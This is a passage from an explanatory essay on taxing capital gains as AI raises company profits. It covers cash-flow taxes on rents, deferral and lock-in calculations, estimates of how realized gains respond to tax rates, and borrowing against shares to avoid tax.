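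A tax on capital income doesn't change this, because a 20% tax takes a fifth of the profit at every level of automation and leaves the most profitable level the same. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the spending that other companies lose, corrects the problem. A higher capital gains tax would not save jobs in this model, though it could pay for support for people who lose them. The model has no savers deciding how much to invest, so it can't show whether the tax would slow growth.

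### Rents, and taxing them inside the company

Economists are most willing to tax the part of a gain that is rent, since the owner would have made the investment without it. Korinek and Lockwood write that a government could in principle tax rents at close to 100% without discouraging anything useful.

Rents are hard to distinguish from profits that investors had to expect before they would invest. An AI developer's large profits may look like a rent once its model exists, but investors may have paid for the training only because they hoped for such profits. A heavy tax on successful investments, with no refund for losses on failed ones, would discourage later attempts. Taxing rents from land and other natural resources is easier to defend, since nobody had to create those resources, but Trammell and Patel put the share of world income from all natural resources at only about 5%. A government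 that wants substantial revenue from rents would have to tax rents from market power.

Taxing rents through shareholders can also fail because the gain goes to whoever holds the shares when investors first expect the rent. If that is a founder who never sells, a tax on sales misses the rent.

The alternative is to tax profits at the company, before they reach investors. A cash-flow tax does this while letting the company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest on its loans. Suppose the tax rate is 21%, investors require a normal return of 8%, and a company spends $100 on equipment. The deduction saves it $21 now. If the equipment brings in $108 next year, the company then pays $22.68 in tax, which is worth $21 today. A project that earns only the normal return therefore bears no net tax. If the equipment brings in $150 instead, the tax is $31.50, worth about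 $29.20 today. The government's net gain is then about $8.20, which is 21% of the present value of the project's return above normal.

In effect, the government pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds, like a silent partner. It can wait while an AI company reinvests everything, because the value of its share of future proceeds grows with the company. This works only if the company eventually makes payouts and reports its profits in the country where it earns them.

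The present US corporate tax partly resembles a cash-flow tax because companies can deduct equipment purchases immediately, but they can generally deduct interest as well. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the two deductions together can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. A true cash-flow tax would also have to refund losses, so that the government shared in failed investments as well as successful ones, but governments find this hard to do.

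A corporate tax is a useful backstop to the capital gains tax because it applies to profits that belong to foreigners, pension funds and founders who never sell, and because nobody has to estimate what a private company's shares are worth. But it taxes a founder and a retired teacher with a few shares at the same rate, so it cannot do what Trammell and Patel want from a progressive tax.

### Revaluations

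The last $100 of the investor's gain came from a fall in the return that investors demand, with no change in the company's dividends. *Putting the 'Finance' into 'Public Finance'* (Aguiar, Moll and Scheuer, 2024) examines who is better off after such a rise. The seller gains because he gets $500 for a share that would otherwise have sold for $400. The buyer is worse off because she pays $100 more for the same dividends. Someone who keeps a share still receives $20 a year, growing at 3%, and can afford no more than before. A government that wants to undo these windfalls should therefore tax sellers, compensate buyers and leave holders alone.

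Their main result covers price changes of any kind. In the simplest version of their model, a person's tax should change by:

shares sold × change in price + shares kept × change in dividends − the person's share of the economy's total gain

The model counts purchases as negative sales and discounts later dividends to present value. The last term only divides up the country's overall gain, for example from selling assets to foreigners at the higher price.

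Suppose instead that the return investors demand stays at 8% and the expected dividend rises from $20 to $25. The price again rises from $400 to $500, but now an owner who keeps the share gains as much as one who sells, because the extra dividends are worth $100. It would then be right to tax the rise in value whether or not the owner sells, as the Haig-Simons definition of income implies.

Aguiar and colleagues prove that taxing unrealized gains no longer gives the best result if the return investors demand changes even slightly. When investors earn different returns on the same asset, taxing unrealized gains isn't best even if dividends are the only cause of the price change. A tax on realized gains combined with a tax on dividends works in all these cases, and the government doesn't need to know why prices moved.

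How much this matters depends on what moves share prices. Aguiar and colleagues read most of the research as showing that changes in dividends explain less than half of the movement, though some economists disagree. According to a policy brief on their work from the UBS Center at the University of Zurich, falling real interest rates have made share values rise faster than profits over recent decades.

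AI could produce either kind of change. The founder's gain presumably reflects higher expected profits, which is the strongest case for taxing it before she sells. But those profits may never arrive. Aguiar and colleagues treat optimism that never leads to higher dividends as a change in discount rates, because someone who keeps the shares receives nothing extra. They cite a finding that founders receive nothing in more than 80% of US venture capital deals. For the broad market, AI might raise dividends while share prices fall. A tax on yearly changes in value would then give shareholders a loss to deduct just as their dividends began to grow faster. The rule Aguiar and colleagues propose would tax the extra dividends.

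Their theory supports taxing gains at sale, but it doesn't support present US law. They would adjust gains for inflation, tax only net sales (so selling one share to buy another isn't taxed), compensate buyers when prices rise, and abolish the step-up in basis. They would also measure the gain from a benchmark price, such as the one people had expected, rather than the price the owner paid. In their idealized case, the tax takes 100% of the accidental gain. With realistic taxes, the rate is lower, but they don't estimate it.

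The theory also assumes that wealth matters only for what it lets people consume. If the founder keeps her shares and the company pays no dividends, she owes no tax for now. People who worry about unequal living standards will find this more acceptable than people who, like Trammell and Patel, worry about the power that comes with owning a billion dollars of shares.

### Taxing gains like wages

A tax return shows a sale price and a basis but does not separate the four parts of a gain, so Congress has to choose one rate for all of them. Korinek and Lockwood consider a government that cannot tell rents from normal returns and cannot raise its consumption tax any further. They find that it should set a higher rate than it would without rents, especially if the rents are large and a few people own them. If AI profits come largely from market power, their finding is an argument for raising the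 rate on capital gains.

Some people in the industry would tax gains the same way as wages, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI. The top rate would rise from 23.8% to 40.8%, including the tax on investment income. If the founder sold everything, she would owe $408 million instead of $238 million. She is the strongest case for the change, because almost none of her gain is inflation or normal return and some of it is payment for her work.

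The case is much weaker for an investor who put in $100 and earned only the normal 8% a year. His gain after ten years is $116, and a 40.8% tax would take $47 of it. That is 54% of the $88 he made after inflation, compared with 31% at the present rate. Corporate tax adds to the burden. The company and a selling shareholder would together pay about $53 of each $100 in profit, up from $39.80. Indexing the basis for inflation would remove part of the excess tax, and a lower rate on modest gains would spare most small investors. The founder, however, would owe nothing at either rate until she sold.

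## Deferral and lock-in

The founder can postpone her tax for as long as she keeps her shares, and the government charges her no interest for the delay. This benefit, known as deferral, gives her a reason to keep shares she would otherwise sell, which economists call lock-in. Deferral and lock-in both depend on how fast the shares rise in value, so AI could change both even if Congress leaves the tax rate unchanged.

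### What a delay is worth

Suppose an investor buys a share for $1 and it grows at a yearly rate g for n years. It is then worth (1 + g)^n. When he sells, he pays tax at rate t on everything above his $1 basis, and keeps:

(1 + g)^n − t × [(1 + g)^n − 1] = (1 + g)^n × (1 − t) + t

The final t appears because he gets his original dollar back without tax.

If he paid tax every year instead, at a rate e, his money would grow at g × (1 − e) a year. The effective annual rate is the value of e that leaves him with the same final wealth:

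[1 + g × (1 − e)]^n = (1 + g)^n × (1 − t) + t

Solving for e gives:

e = 1 − {[(1 + g)^n × (1 − t) + t]^(1/n) − 1} / g

At 5% annual growth, $1 becomes $4.32 after thirty years. A 23.8% tax on the gain takes $0.79 and leaves $3.53. Untaxed money growing at 4.3% a year would also reach $3.53, so the tax reduces the annual return by 0.7 percentage points, an effective annual tax rate of 14%.

| Years held | 5% growth | 10% growth | 15% growth |
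|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| 20 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| 30 | 14% | 9% | 7% |

The rate falls along each row because a tax at sale can never take more than 23.8% of the final value. Over thirty years, losing 23.8% at the end lowers growth by roughly 1 point a year, which is a large part of a 5% return but a small part of a 15% return. A yearly tax has no such limit and takes 1.2 points from a 5% return and 3.6 points from a 15% return. At 15% growth, an investor who pays only at sale ends up with $50.69, almost twice the $25.71 left after paying every year.

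The founder does even better by this measure, because her basis is almost zero. She would keep $762 million after tax if she sold today and $1,524 million if she sold after her shares doubled. Her after-tax proceeds grow as fast as the shares, so the effective annual tax rate on her growth from today onward is zero. The tax due on sale also doubles, from $238 million to $476 million, but she still ends up with more than if she had paid the $238 million now and a tax on each year's gains afterward. After thirty years of 5% growth, she would have $3.3 billion by deferring, compared with $2.3 billion under yearly taxation. At 15% growth, she would have $50.5 billion compared with $19.6 billion.

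### A short boom, a sudden jump and a risky share

These figures assume steady growth for decades, but an AI boom might not last that long. The effective tax rate becomes very low only if growth stays high and the owner doesn't sell. Suppose a share grows by 15% a year for five years and then by 5% a year for twenty-five. The effective annual tax rate over the thirty years is about 12%, much closer to the 14% for steady 5% growth than to the 7% for steady 15% growth. If the investor sells after the first five years, the rate is 19%, compared with 22% for five years of 5% growth.

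When a share price jumps suddenly, deferring the tax benefits the owner only through what the unpaid tax earns afterward, however large the jump. Suppose the founder's entire $1 billion gain arrived in one day, when investors learned of a technical breakthrough. If the shares never moved again and paid no dividends, she would keep $762 million whenever she sold, the same as under a yearly tax. If the shares stayed flat but paid a 5% dividend, she would collect $11.9 million a year, before tax, on the $238 million of tax she had not yet paid.

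Risk adds to the advantage of being taxed at sale rather than yearly, because owners can postpone tax on their gains and deduct their losses at once, as Leiserson points out in *Taxing Wealth*. Suppose an investor buys two shares for $100 each, and a year later one is worth $150 and the other $70. He has a net gain of $20, on which a yearly tax of 23.8 percent would take $4.76. Under present law, he can sell the losing share, deduct the $30 loss from gains he has realized elsewhere, and save $7.14 in tax. He owes nothing on the winning share until he sells it.

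But an expected return of 15% may be high only because the share is risky, and a yearly tax with full refunds for losses would reduce the risk along with the reward. The investor could offset both reductions by borrowing to hold $131 of the share for every $100 he would have held without the tax. He would then earn $26.20 before tax and $20 after it if the share returned 20 points more than his interest cost, and lose $20 after his refund if it returned 20 points less. Taxing the difference between the share's return and his interest cost would therefore leave him no worse off, so escaping that tax is worth little to him when he buys. The 7% rate is right for an investor whose share did grow by 15% a year, but it overstates the advantage he could have expected when he bought it.

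### The return needed to justify selling

Now suppose the founder could move her money into another company. If she keeps each $1 of her shares for n years and then sells, she ends up with (1 + g)^n × (1 − t). If she sells today, she has only 1 − t to reinvest, and that amount becomes her new basis. At a return of r, she ends up with (1 − t) × [(1 + r)^n × (1 − t) + t]. The two are equal when:

(1 + g)^n = (1 + r)^n × (1 − t) + t

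If she would sell in ten years anyway, she needs a return of about 6.2% elsewhere to justify giving up 5%, and about 17.5% to justify giving up 15%. Any investment that returns less leaves her worse off, even if it is more productive than her own company.

The step-up in basis further raises the return she needs to justify switching. Suppose she expects to die in ten years and would keep either investment until then. If she keeps her present shares, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain. If she switches, she pays 23.8% of her money in tax now, and the new investment has to make up the whole loss. It must return about 7.9% a year to match 5% on her present shares, and about 18.2% to match 15%.

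The return an owner needs from a new investment also depends on how long it has to make up the loss. An owner with thirty years to live needs a 6.0% return to justify giving up a 5% return. With five years left she needs 10.9%, and with one year left, 38%. Lock-in is therefore strongest for old people with long-held gains. It is weaker for people with a higher basis. For example, an investor who paid $50 for a share now worth $100, and who would sell in ten years, needs 5.5% to justify giving up 5%.

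Faster growth widens the gap in percentage points. For an owner who would sell in ten years, it goes from 1.2 points when her shares grow by 5% to about 2.5 points when they grow by 15%. But it shrinks from 24% to 16% of the return she gives up. Whether AI worsens lock-in for someone like her depends on how widely returns differ between companies. If the best new company beats hers by 5 points, the tax won't stop her from selling. AI would also put many more people in her position, with large gains and a low basis.

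### Whether lock-in keeps money from new companies

Lock-in would be most costly if AI made old companies obsolete quickly. Suppose a founder's company can earn 15% on new investment and a younger rival can earn 17%. She keeps her shares because she would need to earn 17.5% elsewhere to make up for the tax on selling them. If her decision determined where the money went, the economy would lose 2 percentage points of return on it each year.

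When capital gains tax discourages a founder from selling shares in her company to invest in a rival, it usually doesn't deprive the rival of capital. Selling the shares would transfer them to another investor and leave the old company's data centers and staff where they are. The founder would have cash to put into the rival, but the buyer would have that much less. The rival needs an investor with money, who need not be the founder. Sarin, Summers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking How We Score Capital Gains Tax Reform* that most venture capital comes from large institutions such as pension funds, university endowments, charitable foundations and sovereign wealth funds. These institutions are tax-exempt, so they can move money from an old company to a new one without paying capital gains tax.

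That answers much of the objection, but lock-in still has some drawbacks. The founder has most of her wealth in one company when she might prefer to spread the risk. She may also keep control of a company that somebody else would run better. And a founder who knows the field might pick promising start-ups better than a pension fund can, particularly before the start-ups have anything to show outsiders.

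A more direct form of lock-in happens inside companies. Shareholders owe tax on a dividend at once, but if the company keeps its profits and its shares rise, they owe no tax on the gain until they sell. This encourages mature companies to keep money that newer ones could use better. The evidence that such taxes alter investment is weak, though. Sarin and colleagues cite a study by Danny Yagan that found that cutting the tax on dividends did not affect companies' investment.

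Leiserson adds the cost of advisers who help clients avoid selling, and of portfolios skewed toward assets whose tax can be deferred. He knows of no direct estimate of the total, but he reports clear evidence that people time their sales to save tax. In 2012, realized gains were sharply higher for assets held just over a year, when the lower long-term rate begins to apply.

### How much less people sell when the rate rises

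Economists measure the response of sales with an elasticity, the percentage fall in realized gains divided by the percentage rise in the tax rate. If the rate goes up by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, and people realize 7% less in gains, the elasticity is 0.7. At that elasticity, a small rate increase brings in about 30% of the extra revenue it would have raised if nobody had changed their behavior. With an elasticity above 1, raising the rate reduces revenue.

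The main difficulty in measuring how tax rates affect sales of assets is separating a lasting change in how much people sell from a change in when they sell. In 1986 Congress announced that the top rate would rise the following year. According to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service, realized gains rose from $171 billion in 1985 to $324 billion in 1986, then fell to $144 billion in 1987. Gains in December 1986 were seven times those of the previous December. People rushed to sell before the deadline, so the fall in 1987 is not evidence that a permanently higher rate would halve sales.

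Studies from the 1980s often mixed the two effects. Some compared people with different tax rates in a single year. But people often sell in a year when their income, and so their tax rate, happens to be low, which makes them look very sensitive to the rate. These comparisons produced elasticities as high as 3.8, while studies of national totals over time gave 0.3 to 0.9. When President George H. W. Bush proposed a cut in 1990, the Treasury used 0.98, which implied that the cut would cost almost nothing, and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation used 0.76, which implied that it would cost a substantial amount.

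The effect of a tax change is hard to isolate in national totals, because sales also follow the stock market. Agersnap and Zidar (2021), in *The Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains and Revenue-Maximizing Rates*, compared the United States with Britain, where the rate did not change, around two American tax cuts. Over the first two years or so, the estimated elasticity was about 0.3 for the 1997 cut and 1.7 for the 2003 cut. A few years later, the estimates for both cuts had the wrong sign.

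Differences in tax rates between American states help researchers separate lasting responses from temporary ones, because a state's rate usually lasts and doesn't depend on whether one resident had a good year. According to the Congressional Research Service, Leonard Burman and William Randolph used state rates to isolate the lasting response in tax returns from 1979 to 1983. They found a lasting elasticity of about 0.2, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a temporary elasticity above 6. Alan Auerbach and Jonathan Siegel repeated the analysis for later years with similar results, and found essentially no lasting response among the very wealthy.

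The estimate closest to official practice comes from Dowd, McClelland and Muthitacharoen (2015), in *New Evidence on the Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains*. They followed a large sample of taxpayers from 1999 to 2008 and related each person's gains to the tax rate in the previous, current and following years. They estimated a lasting elasticity of 0.72 and a short-run elasticity of 1.2. But people may take more than one year to finish adjusting. Dowd and McClelland (2024), in *The Sensitivity of the Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains*, corrected a coding error, which raised the lasting elasticity to 0.78, and then added more years of past tax rates. The elasticity fell to 0.49 with two past years, 0.41 with three and 0.59 with four. They attribute the differences among these three estimates to chance and suggest a figure of about 0.6.

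Agersnap and Zidar instead used total gains in each state from 1980 to 2016, a period with 584 changes in state rates, and followed gains for up to ten years after each change. Some of the fall in a state's gains happens because rich people move away, which costs the federal government nothing, so they subtracted an estimate of this effect. Over ten years, they found an elasticity of 0.53 using all the changes, 0.42 using only the large ones, and 0.29 using all of them with adjustments for other state taxes.

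Dowd and McClelland calculate that without immediate migration, the 0.53 estimate would rise to 0.84. They think the migration adjustment may be too large, since it implies that many rich people move within two years of a tax change. When they dropped everyone who had moved between states from their own sample, the elasticity was 0.65, close to the 0.59 for the full sample. That is decent evidence against a large migration effect, though it comes from a different group of taxpayers and a shorter period.

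The state results are also imprecise. In August 2026, at the request of Britain's finance ministry, Agersnap and Zidar combined the restriction to large changes with the adjustment for other taxes (*Capital Gains Elasticities from Large Tax Changes with Controls for Other Taxes*). The ten-year elasticity fell to 0.10. The margin of error runs from about 0.76 to a response in the opposite direction, with people selling more when the rate rises, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.10 as an improved estimate.

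A different approach starts from the fact that people can't, over the long run, realize more gains than they have. The Congressional Research Service's *Boundaries on the Long-Run Realization Response to Changes in Capital Gains Taxes* (2025) puts realized gains at about 60% of all taxable gains that arose between 1987 and 2023. Even if taxes and selling costs disappeared, realized gains could rise by only about two thirds. This implies an elasticity of at most 0.34 with moderate selling costs, and 0.19 if people would realize only 80% of their gains in a world without taxes. The argument is a good reason to distrust very high elasticities, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of tax increases. It limits how far realized gains could rise at a zero rate, and using that limit to estimate how far they would fall at a 40% rate requires assuming a particular curve between the two.

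### From an elasticity to a revenue-maximizing rate

Official estimators assume that realized gains G fall as the tax rate t rises, following G = A × e^(−bt), where e is about 2.718, A reflects everything else that affects gains, and b measures how strongly people respond to the rate. The elasticity is b × t, so it rises with the rate. Revenue is t × G, which is highest when the elasticity reaches 1, at a rate of 1/b. The Joint Committee uses a b of 3.1, which puts the peak at 32%. The Treasury uses 3.25, which puts it at 31%.

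Elasticities rise with the tax rate, so a fair comparison has to use the same rate. The Congressional Research Service converted the main results to a 22% rate and estimated how much revenue a five-percentage-point increase would have raised in 2025.

| Estimate | Elasticity at a 22% rate | Revenue from five more points |
|---|---|---|
| No change in behavior | 0 | $69 billion |
| Ceiling if people would sell 80% of gains | 0.19 | $55 billion |
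| Agersnap and Zidar, years nine and ten | 0.31 | $46 billion |
| Ceiling if people would sell all gains | 0.34 | $44 billion |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | 0.68 | $20 billion |
| Dowd and McClelland | 0.71 | $18 billion |
| Treasury | 0.72 | $17 billion |
| Dowd and colleagues, corrected | 0.98 | −$5 billion |

All but the last estimate show a revenue gain from raising the tax rate by five percentage points, but the size of the gain varies widely. The Congressional Research Service thinks the true elasticity is probably below 0.5 and that official revenue estimates are too pessimistic.

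Revenue-maximizing rates are much less certain than the elasticities behind them. Agersnap and Zidar put the peak at 38% to 47%, based on responses six to ten years after a tax change. The Congressional Research Service puts it at 65%, using its upper limit of 0.34 for the elasticity. Much of the difference comes from the choice of curve. Agersnap and Zidar assume that gains respond to the share of the gain the owner keeps, which implies that people react more strongly as the rate approaches 100%. On their curve, an elasticity of 0.34 at a 22% rate would put the peak at about 43%, not 65%. State tax changes are mostly small and can't show which curve is right at rates the country has not tried for decades.

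### The challenge to the official estimates

Sarin and colleagues argue that official revenue estimates treat postponed sales as lost ones. In their example, $100 of assets grows by 10% a year. At a 20% tax rate, the owner sells every year and pays $4.16 in tax over two years. At 40%, she sells only every second year, so she pays nothing in the first year and $8.40 on a gain of $21 in the second. An economist who looked only at the first year would conclude that the higher rate had eliminated the tax base.

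Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way. In states with high capital gains taxes, investors keep assets longer and have larger gains when they sell. Californians hold for about a year longer than people in low-tax states. But investors who realize long-term gains have held their assets for only about three years on average, so raising the tax by a few percentage points seems unlikely to make most of them wait until death. Sarin and colleagues make an exception for the wealthiest people who choose not to diversify, such as founders with large stakes. This exception matters because AI could increase their share of gains.

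Sarin and colleagues also argue that owners can time fewer of their gains than they once could. The share of long-term gains from sales of company stock fell from 41% in 1997 to 27% in 2012, while the share that reached people through partnerships and similar businesses rose from 23% to 38%. In an investment fund, the manager decides when to sell. This part of the argument is less secure, because Sarin and colleagues also report that Dowd and colleagues found gains from such businesses to be more sensitive to tax rates than other gains, though in data that ended in 2008.

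In 2021, the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that raising the capital gains rate by five percentage points would bring in $123 billion over ten years, 16% of the $759 billion it would bring in if investors did not change their behavior. Using Agersnap and Zidar's elasticity, Sarin and colleagues estimate about $410 billion for the same increase. They also calculate that doubling the rate from 20% to 40% would raise $938 billion over the decade if the elasticity is 0.3, and lose the same amount if it is 0.7.

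That second contrast is exaggerated, because the calculation multiplies the elasticity by the full 100% rise in the rate, which implies that gains fall by 70%. On the curve official estimators use, a starting elasticity of 0.7 would cut gains by about half and leave revenue almost unchanged. The lower elasticity, 0.3, would bring in about $1.1 trillion. Whether doubling the rate is worthwhile therefore still depends on which elasticity is right.

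### What a higher rate would raise now

The Congressional Budget Office's (2024) options for reducing the deficit include raising tax rates on capital gains and dividends by two percentage points, which would raise $110 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Revenue Savings Options*. York and Watson's *Raise the Top Tax Rate on Capital Gains and Dividends* estimates that increasing the top rate from 20% to 30% would raise $362.5 billion over ten years, with little of it in the first few years, and would not change GDP. Cutting the top rate to 15% would reduce revenue by $170.7 billion, according to the Tax Foundation's *Lower the Top Tax Rate on Capital Gains and Dividends*. All these figures include tax on dividends, which shareholders cannot defer once a company has paid the dividend.

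Taxing capital gains and dividends at the same rates as wages would raise less than a 30% top rate. The Tax Foundation's *Tax Capital Gains and Dividends at Ordinary Income Tax Rates* estimates that this would raise $137 billion over ten years, despite losing revenue in the first years, or $75 billion after allowing for slower economic growth. The comparison is rough because this option also changes rates for people on lower incomes. But it suggests that in the Tax Foundation's model, ten-year revenue peaks at a top rate below 37%.

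The official curve leads to a similar result. If all gains were now taxed at 23.8% and the rate rose to 40.8%, revenue would rise by about 1% using the Joint Committee's coefficient and by 32% using the Congressional Research Service's elasticity ceiling of 0.34. Part of the case for taxing gains like wages therefore depends on an elasticity that economists have not settled. The other arguments are that it would be fairer and would remove the reward for disguising pay as capital gains, which would also protect wage-tax revenue.

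A higher rate also strengthens lock-in, because switching investments costs more. At 40.8%, the founder who would sell in ten years needs a new investment to return 7.5% a year to justify giving up a 5% return, up from 6.2%. If she would hold until her death in ten years, she needs 10.7%, up from 7.9%. Faster growth would still lower the effective annual tax rate. Over thirty years, that rate would be 26% for an investor whose shares grow in value by 5% a year and 13% for one whose shares grow by 15%.

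Ending the step-up would weaken lock-in because waiting until death would no longer cancel the tax. Forecasters therefore expect investors to respond less to a higher rate. According to Sarin and colleagues, the Tax Policy Center's elasticity falls from 0.7 to 0.4 if Congress taxes gains at death, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's falls from 0.66 to 0.53 if it ends the step-up. Leiserson cites an estimate by the economist John Ricco that taxing gains at death would raise the revenue-maximizing rate from 33% to 42%. In 2020, Penn Wharton estimated that higher rates on incomes above $1 million and an end to the step-up would together raise $382 billion over ten years, including $204 billion from ending the step-up.

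The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that taxing gains at death would on its own raise $570 billion from 2026 to 2035, about five times as much as raising the rate by two percentage points. The difference is even larger for the founder, because she doesn't plan to sell and only the tax at death would ever apply to her gain. She would still have the use of the unpaid tax for the rest of her life. Only a yearly tax on gains or a charge for the delay could remove that advantage.

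## Borrowing against shares instead of selling them

The founder can spend part of her gain without selling shares by borrowing against them. She can let the debt grow and leave both the shares and the debt to her heirs, who can repay the lender without owing income tax on the gain. According to *Why the ultrawealthy borrow money they don't need* (Lake, 2026), the law professor Edward McCaffery coined the name "buy, borrow, die" in the mid-1990s to help his students understand how wealthy people avoid tax. Several politicians now want to tax such loans, though the best available data suggest that most rich people borrow too little for a tax to raise much.

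### How the strategy works

A bank lends the founder $10 million and takes some of her shares as collateral, which it can sell if she doesn't repay. She owes no tax on the money. US law doesn't count a loan as income because the borrower has to pay it back (Fortune, 2026).

Economists would agree that a shareholder who borrows $10 million has no income from the loan. She gains $10 million in cash and $10 million in debt, so her net wealth doesn't change. When she spends the cash, her consumption rises by $10 million and her net wealth falls by the same amount. The Haig-Simons definition counts income as consumption plus the change in net wealth, so her income from the loan is still zero. The tax system missed the earlier rise in the value of her shares. A nurse owes no tax on a car loan either, but she repays it from wages on which she has paid tax.

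When the founder dies, the step-up cancels her gain, so her heirs can sell enough shares to repay the bank without owing income tax. Her estate may still owe estate tax on the value of the shares minus the debt.

Lenders offer good terms on loans against listed shares because they know what the shares are worth and can sell them quickly. *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes* (Fox and Liscow, 2024) cites interest rates as low as 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate banks charge each other, and assumes that owners of large stakes pledge about $3 of shares for each $1 they borrow. Elon Musk was offered less generous terms when he planned to buy Twitter. He arranged to borrow about $12 billion against $60 billion of Tesla shares, at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, but did not take the loan.

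Shares in a private company make poor collateral because a bank can't easily value or sell them. Until her company goes public, the founder might have to pay much more for a loan, or borrow from the company itself, as Musk did when SpaceX lent him $1 billion.

The largest known borrower is probably Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, who had pledged 413 million of his shares in the company for personal loans as of September 21, 2026, according to Lake. An investment manager whom Lake interviewed said that people borrow against a portfolio more often temporarily than as a continuing practice, for example to cover a tax bill or a property purchase until other money arrives.

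### Twenty years of loans

Suppose the founder borrows $10 million at the end of each year for twenty years, then dies, having paid no interest. At 6% interest, the debt reaches about $368 million. To spend the same amount by selling shares, she would have to sell $13.1 million worth a year, because $3.1 million would go to tax. The last column of the table shows what those shares would have been worth at her death.

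| Share growth and loan rate | Value of shares at death | Debt at death | Debt as share of value | Value given up by selling instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% growth, 6% loan | $2.65 billion | $368 million | 14% | $434 million |
| 15% growth, 6% loan | $16.4 billion | $368 million | 2% | $1.34 billion |
| 15% growth, 16% loan | $16.4 billion | $1.15 billion | 7% | $1.34 billion |

In all three cases her heirs are better off if she borrows, but for different reasons. With 5% growth they gain $66 million, all of it from avoiding the tax. Without a tax on sales, she would lose money by paying 6% to keep shares that grow by 5%. With 15% growth and a 6% loan, the heirs gain $976 million, but about two thirds of that comes from borrowing at a lower rate than the shares grew, which an investor with no unrealized gain could also do.

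If the loan rate rises to 16%, the tax is again the only reason to borrow. Faster growth therefore makes borrowing against shares much more profitable only if interest rates stay low, as they do in Maresca's model of automated labor.

The strategy also depends on the last step. If the founder had to repay the $368 million herself, she would have to sell $483 million of shares to cover the loan and the tax on the sale. With 5% growth, she would have done better to sell a few shares every year.

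### When the price falls

If the shares pledged as collateral lose value, the lender can make a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral or for repayment. In the 5% case, the founder would have pledged about 42% of her shares by the twentieth year, at $3 of shares for each $1 of debt. If the share price fell modestly, she could meet a margin call by pledging more shares.

Suppose instead that the price falls by 75% and the bank demands repayment. Her shares are now worth $663 million. She has to sell $483 million of them to cover the $368 million debt and $115 million in tax, which leaves her with $180 million. She owes tax on almost the whole sale price, even though the price was much higher a year earlier. If she had sold shares every year instead of borrowing, she would have $555 million after the same crash.

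In the two cases with 15% growth, the same crash in any of the twenty years would leave her with more than $3 of shares for each $1 of debt. The danger is greater for anyone who borrows a large part of the shares' value at once. Fox and Liscow also point out that a forced sale of a large block can push the price down further and set off margin calls for other borrowers.

AI could raise interest rates and lower share prices even while profits grow, so a founder whose company is doing well could still face a margin call.

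### How much the rich borrow

Fox and Liscow measured how common the strategy is using the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which collects data every three years on households' assets, unrealized gains, debts and income. The survey deliberately includes many rich people. Of the 4,595 households in 2022, 256 had more than $62 million, the cutoff for the wealthiest 0.1%, while a random sample would have included about five.

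The researchers define economic income as adjusted gross income, roughly what a tax return reports before deductions, plus the year's increase in unrealized gains. The survey samples different households each time, so they could not follow anyone from year to year. Instead, they calculated how fast each wealth group's unrealized gains grew on average from 1989 to 2022 and applied that rate to the group's latest total. They estimated new borrowing the same way. Using average growth smooths out booms and crashes, so the study is better evidence about a typical year than about any particular one.

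The survey leaves out people on the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, because they could not be kept anonymous. For them, Fox and Liscow combined Forbes's wealth estimates with IRS figures for the highest-income taxpayers. The table gives averages for 2004 to 2022.

| Wealth group | Share of economic income that reaches a tax return | Federal income tax as share of economic income |
|---|---|---|
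| Bottom 50% | 98% | 1.7% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 87% | 9.9% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 75% | 13.7% |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 67% | 15.8% |
| Top 0.1%, without the Forbes 400 | 50% | 12.1% |
| Forbes 400 | 48% | 9.6% |

The top 1% as a whole report 60% of their economic income on tax returns, or about 70% after adjusting gains for inflation. Business income makes up 20% of their economic income, salaries 16%, realized capital gains 16%, and interest and dividends 7%. A quarter of households in the top 1% report 37% or less of their economic income, and another quarter report 77% or more.

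The top 1%, not counting the Forbes 400, owed $1.02 trillion in 2022, equal to about 4% of their $23 trillion in unrealized gains. Two thirds of this debt was mortgages on first and second homes, and 12% was loans against securities. Their new borrowing that year was $62 billion, about 2% of their economic income, while their new unrealized gains were about 40% of it. For the top 0.1%, new borrowing was 1% of economic income and new unrealized gains were 50%. If the top 1% had sold assets instead of taking out new loans, their average tax rate would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher.

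Debt also does not build up with age, as it would if many people were rolling over their loans until death. More than half of households in the top 1% owe less than 0.1% of their wealth. About 15% owe more than 5%, and some of them may well be using the strategy.

Rich people don't borrow more, because most of them don't need to. Fox and Liscow estimate consumption from each group's income and the change in its wealth, and find that the top 1% spend less than the income they report for tax. Only about 15% of these households spend more than their reported income. The rest can live on taxed income, keep their appreciating assets and leave them to heirs, which Fox and Liscow call "buy, save, die".

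With 5% growth, borrowing for twenty years saves the founder $62 million in tax on the shares she would otherwise have sold. The step-up then cancels $631 million in tax on the shares she kept.

### What the survey could miss

The survey has no borrowing data for the 400 people most associated with the strategy. Fox and Liscow used companies' disclosures and rough calculations to estimate that the Forbes billionaires have about $100 billion in debt and that their new borrowing is under 2% of their economic income. A Forbes analysis they cite elsewhere found that about a fifth of the people on the list whose wealth was mainly in listed companies had pledged large amounts of stock, worth $185 billion in November 2021. If each $1 of debt were backed by $3 of shares, that stock would support about $62 billion in loans, so the $100 billion estimate is at least plausible.

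Public companies must disclose the shares their executives pledge, including shares held through another entity. One study of these disclosures found that chief executives had pledged shares in only about 4% of cases, counting each company once for each year. Ellison and Musk, whose pledges are very large, appear to be exceptions.

Estate tax returns match the survey less closely. Among estates of more than $50 million, debts came to 4.2% of assets, compared with 0.6% to 0.8% for people over 70 with that much wealth in the survey. Some of the gap probably arises because people give assets away before they die, which raises their debts as a share of the assets that remain. But the returns cover people at death, when the borrowing strategy ends, and it would be unwise to dismiss a difference that is at least fivefold.

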